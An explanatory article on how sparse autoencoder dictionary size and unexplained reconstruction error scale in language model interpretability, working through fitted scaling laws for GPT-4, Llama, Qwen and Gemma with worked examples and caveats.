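# How the number of features and the unexplained error change as language models scale

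## What are features, dictionaries and reconstruction error?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the trained network produces its outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first step decomposition, which means breaking the network into simpler parts that people can then describe and test. Whether that is feasible for a large model depends on how many parts there are and how much they leave out.

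### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how these vectors build up. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector the model looks up for it. Each layer reads the token's current vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

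The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Its individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Interpreting the coordinates one by one is therefore unlikely to be a good way to understand the model.

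### Features as directions

Most researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, has two parts: an activation breaks down into features that people can understand separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature i has direction wᵢ and strength fᵢ on some token, the activation is

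x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The strengths can be very complicated functions of the text, but the last step, from strengths to activation, is a plain sum. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as x = Az, where A has one column per feature and z is a long list of strengths, none negative and at most K of them nonzero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates this idea from the further claim that a linear function can also read the features back from the activation. People often conflate the two.

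Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has decent support, but the strong version is false for at least some models. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), also loosened the meaning of "direction". He considers the essential properties to be that features add together and that a stronger feature has a longer vector. A feature could then occupy several dimensions, with values that form a continuous curve, such as a circle for the days of the week. Researchers call this a feature manifold.

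There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. All three make features hard to count, because the first allows endlessly many, the second ties the count to human concepts, and the third depends on a network that nobody has trained.

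### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in the features that overlap with it. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few tokens.

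*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length one from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, then applying the ReLU function, which replaces any negative result with zero.

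| Active features | Activation | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three at strength 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature perfectly, but when two features are active it recovers each at half strength. When three are active on the same token, they cancel out, and no decoder could distinguish that token from one with no active features. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

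Small networks learn arrangements like this in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

### The sparse autoencoder

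In a real model nobody knows the arrows in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover them from activations alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version in two lines:

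z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation x of d numbers into a much longer list z of n numbers, each the strength of one latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by its latent's strength, to get the rebuilt activation x̂. The two b terms are learned offsets. The set of directions is the dictionary, and n is the dictionary size.

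Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues therefore use a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so no penalty is needed. Exactly k latents are then active per token. For other SAEs, researchers report the average number, called L0.

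A latent is a learned unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. The researcher chooses the number of latents, n, so a dictionary with 16 million latents is not by itself evidence that the model has 16 million features.

Some of those latents may also do nothing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. But 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones, roughly 12 million. Better training can greatly reduce the share of dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead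 latents without countermeasures, and 7% with them in a dictionary of 16 million.

### An example by hand

Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations and an SAE has four latents, with these directions:

- latent 1: (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- latent 3: (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- latent 4: (−0.6, −0.8, 0)

Suppose also that these happen to be the model's true features, and that on one token the first three are active at strengths 4, 3 and 1. The activation is then (4, 2.6, 1.8). Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with all offsets at zero. Its dot products come out at 4, 3, 1 and −4.48. With k = 2 the SAE keeps latents 1 and 2, and the rebuilt vector is

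4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.8, 2.4)

The reconstruction error is (0, 0.8, −0.6), with squared length 1. It equals the contribution of the feature that the SAE's dictionary was too small to include.

The usual summary of such errors is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the mean is zero, this token's squared distance is 16 + 6.76 + 3.24 = 26, so its squared error of 1 gives a ratio of 1/26, or 3.8%. If a second token has squared error 3 and squared distance 14, the FVU over both is (1 + 3)/(26 + 14), or 10%.

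Allowing three active latents would remove the error on the first token. So would keeping k = 2 and adding a fifth latent in the direction (0, 0.82, 0.57), which blends features 2 and 3 in the proportions this token has. Its dot product is 3.16, so it displaces latent 2, and latents 1 and 5 together rebuild the activation exactly. The added latent removes the error but reveals nothing new about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent while explaining nothing.

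FVU can also make an SAE look better than it is. In many models, a few huge values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction well gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

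### Reading a power law with a floor

Plots of error against dictionary size usually come with a fitted curve of the form

error = e + a × n^(−α)

The second term is a power law, so multiplying n by a fixed factor divides the term by a fixed factor. The constant e is the floor, the error the curve predicts for an unlimited dictionary at the same sparsity. In an invented example with a floor of 0.10 and α = 0.5, if 1,000 latents give an error of 0.50, then 4,000 give 0.30, 16,000 give 0.20 and 64,000 give 0.15. Each quadrupling halves the part of the error above the floor. On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, while a curve with a floor flattens out. Gao and colleagues got substantially better fits by including a floor. The floor is still an extrapolation, and it applies to one kind of SAE at one level of sparsity.

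Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why reconstruction error might follow a power law. Each feature is either on or off, and the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). An SAE with n latents does best by using them for the n most common features. The remaining error is the sum of the other features' frequencies, which falls as n^(−α). In this model, the error approaches zero as n grows because every feature eventually gets a latent. If the error levelled off above zero, that would therefore suggest another cause, such as structure in the activations that is not a sparse sum of directions, or a failure of training.

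### Two kinds of dark matter

Researchers have used the phrase "dark matter" for both of these shortfalls, which are easy to confuse. Olah introduced it in July 2024 for features too rare to extract. Anthropic's largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops there. Olah inferred that a great many rarer features were missing, and compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, October 2024) used the phrase for the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

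A dictionary can gain many features while the unexplained variance barely changes. A feature that fires at strength 1 on one token in ten million adds about one ten-millionth to the average squared error if the dictionary lacks it. A million such features add 0.1, which is half a percentage point of FVU if the average squared distance is 20, as in the two-token example. A bigger dictionary could find all million of them, a major success in Olah's sense, and still leave most of the error unexplained. That would happen if most of the error came from a dense, noise-like component that no short list of directions captures. Engels and colleagues found a part of the error that stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened. The fifth latent in the hand example shows the reverse case, in which the unexplained variance falls but the dictionary finds no missing feature.

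### Growth relative to what, and error measured how

Whether the number of parts "grows faster than the model" depends on how model growth is measured. Parameters are the easiest measure to count. The number of parts grows faster than parameters if doubling the parameters more than doubles the number of live latents needed to reach the same FVU at the same sparsity. Another measure is loss, the model's average prediction error on text. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so the number of latents could grow more slowly than parameters and still rise steeply for each improvement in loss. Capability, meaning performance on actual tasks, is the loosest measure of the three, because better data or training can raise it without adding parameters. Whichever measure is used, the number of latents an SAE needs is only a proxy for the number of features in the model.

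There are two natural ways to measure the unexplained part. FVU is the fraction of the activation's variance that is missing from the reconstruction. The other way is to run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse its predictions get, using either the rise in loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. The two measures can disagree, because leaving out a large component that later layers don't use raises FVU a lot without harming the predictions, while leaving out a small one that they do use may barely raise FVU but make the predictions much worse.

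## How does reconstruction improve as the dictionary grows?

For a fixed subject model, reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, but each further reduction takes many more latents than the last. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4. With 32 latents active per token, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gives an FVU of about 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million.

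### The first scaling laws

Anthropic's interpretability team published the first scaling laws for SAEs in April 2024. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best balance, the team trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varied both quantities, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

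A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported the same analysis for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also grew as power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster, though the researchers warned that this might change at higher compute budgets.

The loss in these laws includes the sparsity penalty, with λ set to 5, so it can fall because the SAE rebuilds activations better or because it uses fewer or weaker latents. Anthropic's team saw cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%.

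The penalty also strongly affects the error. With 131,072 latents on the four-layer model, a penalty of 10 gave about 9 active latents per token and an FVU of 0.25, while a penalty of 2 gave about 82 active latents and an FVU of 0.10. The error for a given dictionary size is therefore hard to interpret without the number of active latents.

### The joint law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues got around this by using TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents at k. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, trained each SAE until its error had practically stopped falling, and fitted a single formula to the results:

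L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the FVU. The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (α is just a constant here, not the exponent of a power law.)

For any fixed k this is a power law with a floor. The terms containing ln n add up to (β_n + γ ln k) × ln n, so the first exponential is a constant times n to the power β_n + γ ln k. The second exponential doesn't contain n at all, so it is the floor. For k = 32, where ln k = 3.466, the pieces are:

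- exponent: −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.1626
- multiplier: exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.494
- floor: exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199

The law for 32 active latents is therefore L = 1.494 × n^(−0.1626) + 0.199. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents reduces the first term from 0.158 to 0.101 and the total from 0.357 to 0.300. This removes about a third of the error above the 0.199 floor, but only a sixth of the whole error. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/0.1626), or about 71, times as many latents. Reducing the FVU to 0.25 would take about a billion latents.

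The same calculation for k = 128 gives a steeper curve and a slightly lower floor:

| Active latents (k) | Exponent | Floor | FVU at 1 million latents | FVU at 16 million latents | Growth in n that halves the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 71 times |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 23 times |

By this formula, an SAE with 1 million latents and 128 active per token has a lower error than one with 16 million latents and 32 active. With only 32 active, an SAE would need about 70 million latents to match that error. Allowing more active latents therefore lowers the error far more efficiently than enlarging the dictionary, but each token's explanation then has four times as many parts.

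All the entries for 1 million and 16 million latents are extrapolations. The converged runs that Gao and colleagues plotted had on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents, with k from 32 to 512. They also trained a dictionary of 16 million latents, but didn't have the compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of this series.

The formula also holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. The exponent depends partly on the kind of SAE. At 128 active latents, error fell faster with n for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with the older ReLU encoder.

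### Training to convergence or to a budget

The joint law describes SAEs trained to convergence, meaning until more training no longer helps. This gives the lowest error the method can reach with n latents. Anthropic instead sought the lowest error for a given compute budget, even if the SAE would have improved with more training.

Gao and colleagues fitted a law of the second kind as well:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

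C is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. At one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an FVU of 0.31, and at a hundred times that compute, it gives 0.24. Halving the part of the FVU above the floor takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

The floor in this law is 0.09. In the joint law it is 0.20 at k = 32 and falls only to 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k plotted. Both fits are for the same subject model, so the fitted floor depends a lot on which runs are included. Whether the floor corresponds to anything in the activations is a separate question.

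Stopping early makes sense for language models, because people care about their predictions, not how their parameters are arranged. SAEs are trained for their latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. Gao and colleagues therefore considered the compute-budget approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, although they thought a practical training run should stop somewhere between the two approaches.

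The compute needed to reach convergence grows quickly with dictionary size. The number of training tokens required grew with the number of latents, n, as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and n^0.65 for GPT-4. In one sweep over dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents, runs needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the dictionary size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). At n^0.65, sixteen times as many latents need about six times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to latents times tokens, it increases almost a hundredfold.

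Larger dictionaries probably need more training tokens partly because they need a lower learning rate. The largest rate at which training still converged shrank as 1/√n. If the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the rate, that alone makes the token requirement grow as n^0.5, which is most of the observed growth. Larger dictionaries also contain rarer latents, which need more text to converge because they are active less often.

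The number of tokens needed for convergence grows surprisingly slowly. With k fixed, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of the tokens, so giving every latent the same number of examples would take tokens in proportion to n. If tokens grow as n^0.65 instead, the average latent in a dictionary sixteen times larger gets only 38% as many examples. One plausible explanation is that the test for convergence measures total error, to which the rarest latents contribute almost nothing, so a run can pass while those latents are still poorly trained. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend has to break eventually, because otherwise the number of examples per latent would go to zero.

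### Why a lower error is not a like-for-like gain

Comparing the errors of SAEs with different n is not quite fair, even when they have fully converged, because a larger dictionary has more ways to describe each activation. Gao and colleagues call this a looser information bottleneck.

A rough count shows how much looser it gets. Specifying which 32 latents are active, out of 1 million, takes about 520 bits. Out of 16 million it takes about 650 bits, because each of the 32 choices carries four more bits. Some of the fall in FVU from 0.36 to 0.30 is what those extra 130 bits buy. Specifying 128 latents out of 1 million takes about 1,840 bits, which helps explain why raising k lowers the error so much more. (The strengths of the latents carry information too, and this count ignores them.)

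Gao and colleagues also tested the latents themselves. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and measured on GPT-2 small how well the best single latent did each one. Larger dictionaries generally did better, which is some evidence that the extra latents are useful, though only for properties the researchers had thought of in advance.

### Other models, other exponents

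O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar curves for text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole passage. They embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers, then trained TopK SAEs with roughly 3,000 to 14,000 latents and k between 16 and 128. The error fell as n^(−0.12) to n^(−0.18), and it fell faster when k was larger, as with GPT-4.

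These exponents look almost identical to GPT-4's, but O'Neill and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor. A power law of that form drawn through GPT-4's total error between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, at k = 32, would have an exponent of only about 0.09, so the error fell faster for the embeddings. The embedding dictionaries also varied in size by less than a factor of five, too narrow a range to reveal a floor.

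In the model from Michaud and colleagues, feature frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), and this determines the error's exponent α. So one can estimate α by ranking the latents of a trained SAE by how often they are active and measuring the slope of frequency against rank on a log-log plot.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) measured this ranking for three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In the middle of the ranking, frequency was proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.00 and −1.20, which would put α between 0 and 0.2. The exponent of 0.16 for GPT-4 is within that range.

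This agreement deserves little weight because the subject models are different, latents need not match features, and the frequencies of the rarest latents fell faster than a power law. Peter and Søgaard also trained on only 50 million tokens, so their rare latents may not have had enough examples. Michaud and colleagues measured much shallower slopes, −0.57 and −0.74, in two other SAEs for the Gemma 2 family. They took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula gives a negative α for any slope shallower than −1, so these two SAEs don't fit the simple model.

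A power law in the error also doesn't prove that the SAE keeps finding new features. In the same model, an SAE can lower its error by covering one common feature manifold with more and more latents, which can produce a power law too.

Peter and Søgaard then used the ranking to shrink a dictionary after training. The order of the latents doesn't affect the reconstruction, so they sorted the latents by average squared strength, kept only the first part of the list, and reduced k in proportion. At every size, this gave a lower error than keeping the same number of latents in the original order. An SAE trained from the start so that its first 16,000 and 32,000 latents each form a working dictionary had an even lower error, but the latents of the sorted dictionaries were easier to interpret. Much of the reconstruction therefore depends on a small part of the dictionary, as one would expect if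 the later latents are rarer and add less.

### How much data a larger dictionary needs

Gao and colleagues counted every token that an SAE processes in training. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates that total from the number of distinct activations in the training set. The two numbers can differ greatly because an SAE can train on the same stored activations many times.

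The experiments used the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. They covered four dictionary sizes and three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens). Each combination had eight SAEs, ranging from one trained only on fresh activations to one that made 128 passes through a set 1/128 as large. All 96 SAEs were scored on the same million tokens, which were not in any of their training data.

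In each case the error fell quickly as the training set grew and then levelled off. The table gives the results for the largest budget. The third column shows the smallest training set whose FVU came within 0.005 of the best.

| Latents | Lowest FVU | Different activations needed | Passes through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.347 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 0.319 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.297 | 80 million | 16 |
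| 128,000 | 0.280 | 160 million | 8 |

Each time the dictionary doubled in size, it needed twice as many different activations, or about 1,250 per latent. The proportionality is approximate because the tested sizes were a factor of two apart. If it held up to 16 million latents, a dictionary of that size would need about 20 billion different activations.

This requirement grows faster than n^0.65, but the two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues trained small dictionaries to convergence on billions of tokens, far more than the tens of millions of different activations that were enough here. A requirement proportional to n would overtake one proportional to n^0.65 only in much larger dictionaries, which is one way the n^0.65 trend could break.

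SAEs also tolerate repeated data unusually well. The smallest dictionary in the table was trained for 64 passes over its data with almost no loss in quality. In language model training, repeated text keeps its value for about 4 passes and adds nothing after about 16, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025).

Koriagin and colleagues summarised their runs in a law for explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU:

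explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

D is the dictionary size in thousands of latents. The first subtracted term accounts for having too few latents and the second for having too little data. N_eff is the effective number of activations in millions, which gives repeated data less weight with each pass. This reduction begins sooner for larger dictionaries, after roughly 24 passes with 16,000 latents and roughly 8 with 128,000.

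Training the largest dictionary on 160 million activations, each seen eight times, works about as well as training it on 910 million fresh ones. With 10 million activations seen 128 times, the amount of training is the same, but the result is only as good as with about 90 million fresh ones. The penalty from limited data rises from 0.017 to 0.051, an increase larger than the whole gain from doubling the dictionary.

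The exponent for dictionary size, 0.486, is three times GPT-4's at the same sparsity. Taken literally, it means that halving the error above the floor would take about four times as many latents, compared with 71 times as many for GPT-4. Much of this gap may come from the fitting. The law has a floor of 0.24, and a higher floor requires a steeper curve to fit the same points. If the floor is set at 0.20 instead, the four FVUs in the table are 0.147, 0.119, 0.097 and 0.080 above it. Each is about 0.8 times the one before, so they fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3 reasonably well. An eightfold range of dictionary sizes is too narrow to show which floor is right, particularly with one run per setting. Whichever floor is used, the measured error fell from 0.35 to 0.28 over that range.

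The levelling-off has a limitation that matters more for interpretability, which is that an SAE can't learn a latent for a feature that never occurs in its training set, however often it goes through the data. Koriagin and colleagues note that if a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and the U activations are independent samples, the chance that the training set lacks the feature is (1 − p)^U.

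For a feature active on one token in ten million, the chance that it never occurs in the training data is about 14% with 20 million activations and practically zero with 160 million. For a feature active on one token in a hundred million, the chance is 82% with 20 million activations and 20% with 160 million. Even when such a feature occurs, the SAE may train on only one or two different examples of it. Activations come from running text, so neighbouring ones resemble each other and the true coverage is worse than the formula suggests.

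Such rare features add almost nothing to the error, so the error can plateau even if the sample lacks the ones that a larger dictionary is supposed to find. The plateau shows only that more data would not noticeably improve the reconstruction of ordinary text.

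## Do larger language models need larger dictionaries?

Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same unexplained error as smaller models, as long as the number of active latents stays fixed. In the closest comparisons between models of different sizes, an SAE with a given number of latents leaves more of the larger model's activations unexplained. These comparisons don't show how fast the dictionary must grow to make up for this, or whether the extra latents correspond to extra features.

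### Models in the GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues tested this on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that shared the same architecture and training setup. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through each model, rescaled them to the same length and trained SAEs of several sizes with k = 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their scaling exponents were also worse, meaning the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

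Ignoring any difference in floors, the larger model would need a fixed multiple of the smaller model's latents if their exponents were equal, but that multiple grows as the target error falls if the larger model's exponent is smaller. The exponent was about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, against 0.16 for GPT-4 at k = 32. If both numbers describe the error above a floor, halving that error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 71 times as many for GPT-4, so each halving increases the ratio of GPT-4's dictionary size to GPT-2 small's about fivefold. Model size may not be the only cause, because GPT-2 small belongs to an older family and its activations came from three-quarters of the way through the model.

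The GPT-4 experiment shows the direction of the trend with model size but not its rate. Gao and colleagues describe it in one sentence and a plot, and their text gives no parameter counts or fitted exponents for the smaller models. They tested one value of k at one relative depth. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. They found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features there. If larger models make more use of long contexts, short texts would understate the difference between model sizes.

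### Comparisons at matched settings

The cleanest numbers come from Koriagin and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Each SAE had 32,000 latents and was trained on 1.28 billion tokens, using activations from a layer near the middle of its model. The FVU was 0.204 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.257 for the one with 8 billion, and in between for the one with 4 billion. The unexplained fraction was about a quarter larger for the largest model than for the smallest. The experiment used only one dictionary size, so it can't show whether the exponent differed too.

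Google's Gemma 2 models gave a different result. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they estimated the exponent that describes how fast the error falls with dictionary size at 50 active latents. They compared it with the curvature of the activations, which is roughly how far neighbouring activations depart from a flat plane. The layers of both models followed the same trend. A formula fitted to the smaller model's layers predicted 92% of the variation in the exponent among the larger model's layers, and the reverse prediction reached 97%. The two models therefore had about the same exponent at the same curvature, though model size could still matter by changing the curvature.

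Zaher and colleagues also note that the exponents of both Gemma models at five-sixths depth are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's, which is 0.18 at k = 50. GPT-4's exponent describes only the error above the floor, while the Gemma exponents describe the whole error, so their similarity doesn't show that size hardly matters. Three layers of the 2B model had enough dictionary sizes to fit a floor, and the exponent above it was 0.38 to 0.40. Compared with those layers, GPT-4's error above the floor falls less than half as steeply, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. This comparison is still rough because the SAEs also differed in type and training.

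| Source | Models | Held equal | Result for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 family | Architecture, relative depth, 32 active latents | More latents for the same error, worse exponent |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 32,000 latents, training tokens, roughly the middle layer | FVU of 0.257 instead of 0.204 |
| Zaher and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 50 active latents, curvature | About the same exponent |

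Other collections cover more than one model but are hard to compare across sizes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trained SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3, but only on the first nine layers of the largest. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses dictionaries for Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary spans many checkpoints from its model's training, and its explained variance was measured on the same activations it was fitted to. Llama Scope covers only Llama 3.1 8B and has one sparsity level and two dictionary sizes per layer, which Engels and colleagues considered too few to study the effect of sparsity or dictionary size.

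### More latents without more features

A natural explanation for why larger models need more latents is that they represent more features. This also fits their worse exponent, which in the model from Michaud and colleagues means that rare features account for a larger share of the activity. But a larger model could need more latents even if it had the same features.

Suppose a small model and a large one have the same 10,000 features, which all point in perpendicular directions and are equally strong when active. Each token activates 32 features in the small model and 64 in the large one. An SAE with 10,000 latents, 32 of them active on each token, can rebuild the small model's activations perfectly but misses half the squared length of the large model's. To rebuild the large model's activations perfectly with 32 active latents, an SAE needs each latent to stand for a pair of features. There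 are about 50 million pairs, and if any combination of features can occur, the SAE needs nearly all of them. The large model therefore needs about 5,000 times as many latents, even though it has the same number of features.

A similar error also doesn't show that two models have a similar number of features, because a larger model could gain many rare features with hardly any change in the error. The GPT-4 experiment measures how hard the activations are to describe with 32 directions at a time. That still matters in practice, because anyone explaining a model with an SAE has to label the latents whether or not they match features.

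### Wider activations

Larger models usually have wider residual streams. Gemma 2 2B's has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B's has 3,584. When an SAE has k active latents, its reconstruction lies in a k-dimensional subspace of the residual stream (ignoring the offset). The same k is a smaller fraction of the dimensions in a wider stream.

For activations that are pure noise, a rough count estimates how error falls as an SAE gains latents. An SAE that uses k of its n latents at a time can choose from about nᵏ/k! slices. In d dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within squared error ε of a given slice shrinks roughly as ε^((d−k)/2). Multiplying the two and setting the result to 1 gives an error proportional to n^(−2k/(d−k)). With k = 32, the exponent's magnitude is about 0.09 for 768 dimensions and 0.04 for 1,536, so doubling the dimension roughly halves it even though noise has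 no features. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional noise at k = 32 and measured 0.04, about half the ideal value of 0.09.

Real activations have far more structure than noise and don't vary freely in every dimension. Zaher and colleagues estimated their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which they vary locally, at only about 15 to 26 in the six Gemma layers they examined most closely. They then trained SAEs on artificial surfaces with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16, all in the same 128-dimensional space. Among surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, that dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell. The width of the residual stream may therefore matter less than whether intrinsic dimension grows with model size, which researchers can estimate without training an SAE.

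### A fixed number of active latents

Using k = 32 for every model assumes that a token activates no more features in a large model than in a small one. k could instead grow with model size, but there is no agreed rule for how fast. If k were proportional to the width of the residual stream, for example, 50 active latents in Gemma 2 2B would correspond to 78 in Gemma 2 9B.

The choice of k, the number of active latents per token, could reverse the result. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 latents, Koriagin and colleagues got an FVU of 0.32 with 32 active latents and 0.24 with about 100. This drop is larger than the 0.053 gap between the two Qwen models. Sparsity may not account for the whole drop, because the second SAE was a JumpReLU SAE, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold. Still, if k could roughly triple between the small Qwen model and the large one, the large one might use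 more latents to explain each token without needing a larger dictionary.

### Training and layers

Too little training can also lower the measured exponent. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on Llama, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents cut the FVU by 0.067 with 1.28 billion training tokens, but only by 0.034 with 128 million. Plain power-law fits give exponents of 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. If SAEs for larger models take longer to train, using the same training budget for every model would lower the measured exponents for the larger ones.

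Incomplete training is probably a minor problem for the GPT-4 experiment, since Gao and colleagues label it with the notation they use for SAEs trained to convergence. It is probably minor for the Qwen comparison too, because doubling the training of a 32,000-latent SAE on Llama improved its FVU by less than 0.001. It is more serious for Gemma Scope, because Zaher and colleagues estimate that its dictionaries with 1 million latents received only about a quarter of the tokens they needed to converge. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained with 16,000 and 65,000 latents had the same learning rate, although larger dictionaries generally need a lower one. In one attention layer of the smallest Qwen model, their larger dictionary had unusually low explained variance, which they attribute partly to difficulty in training.

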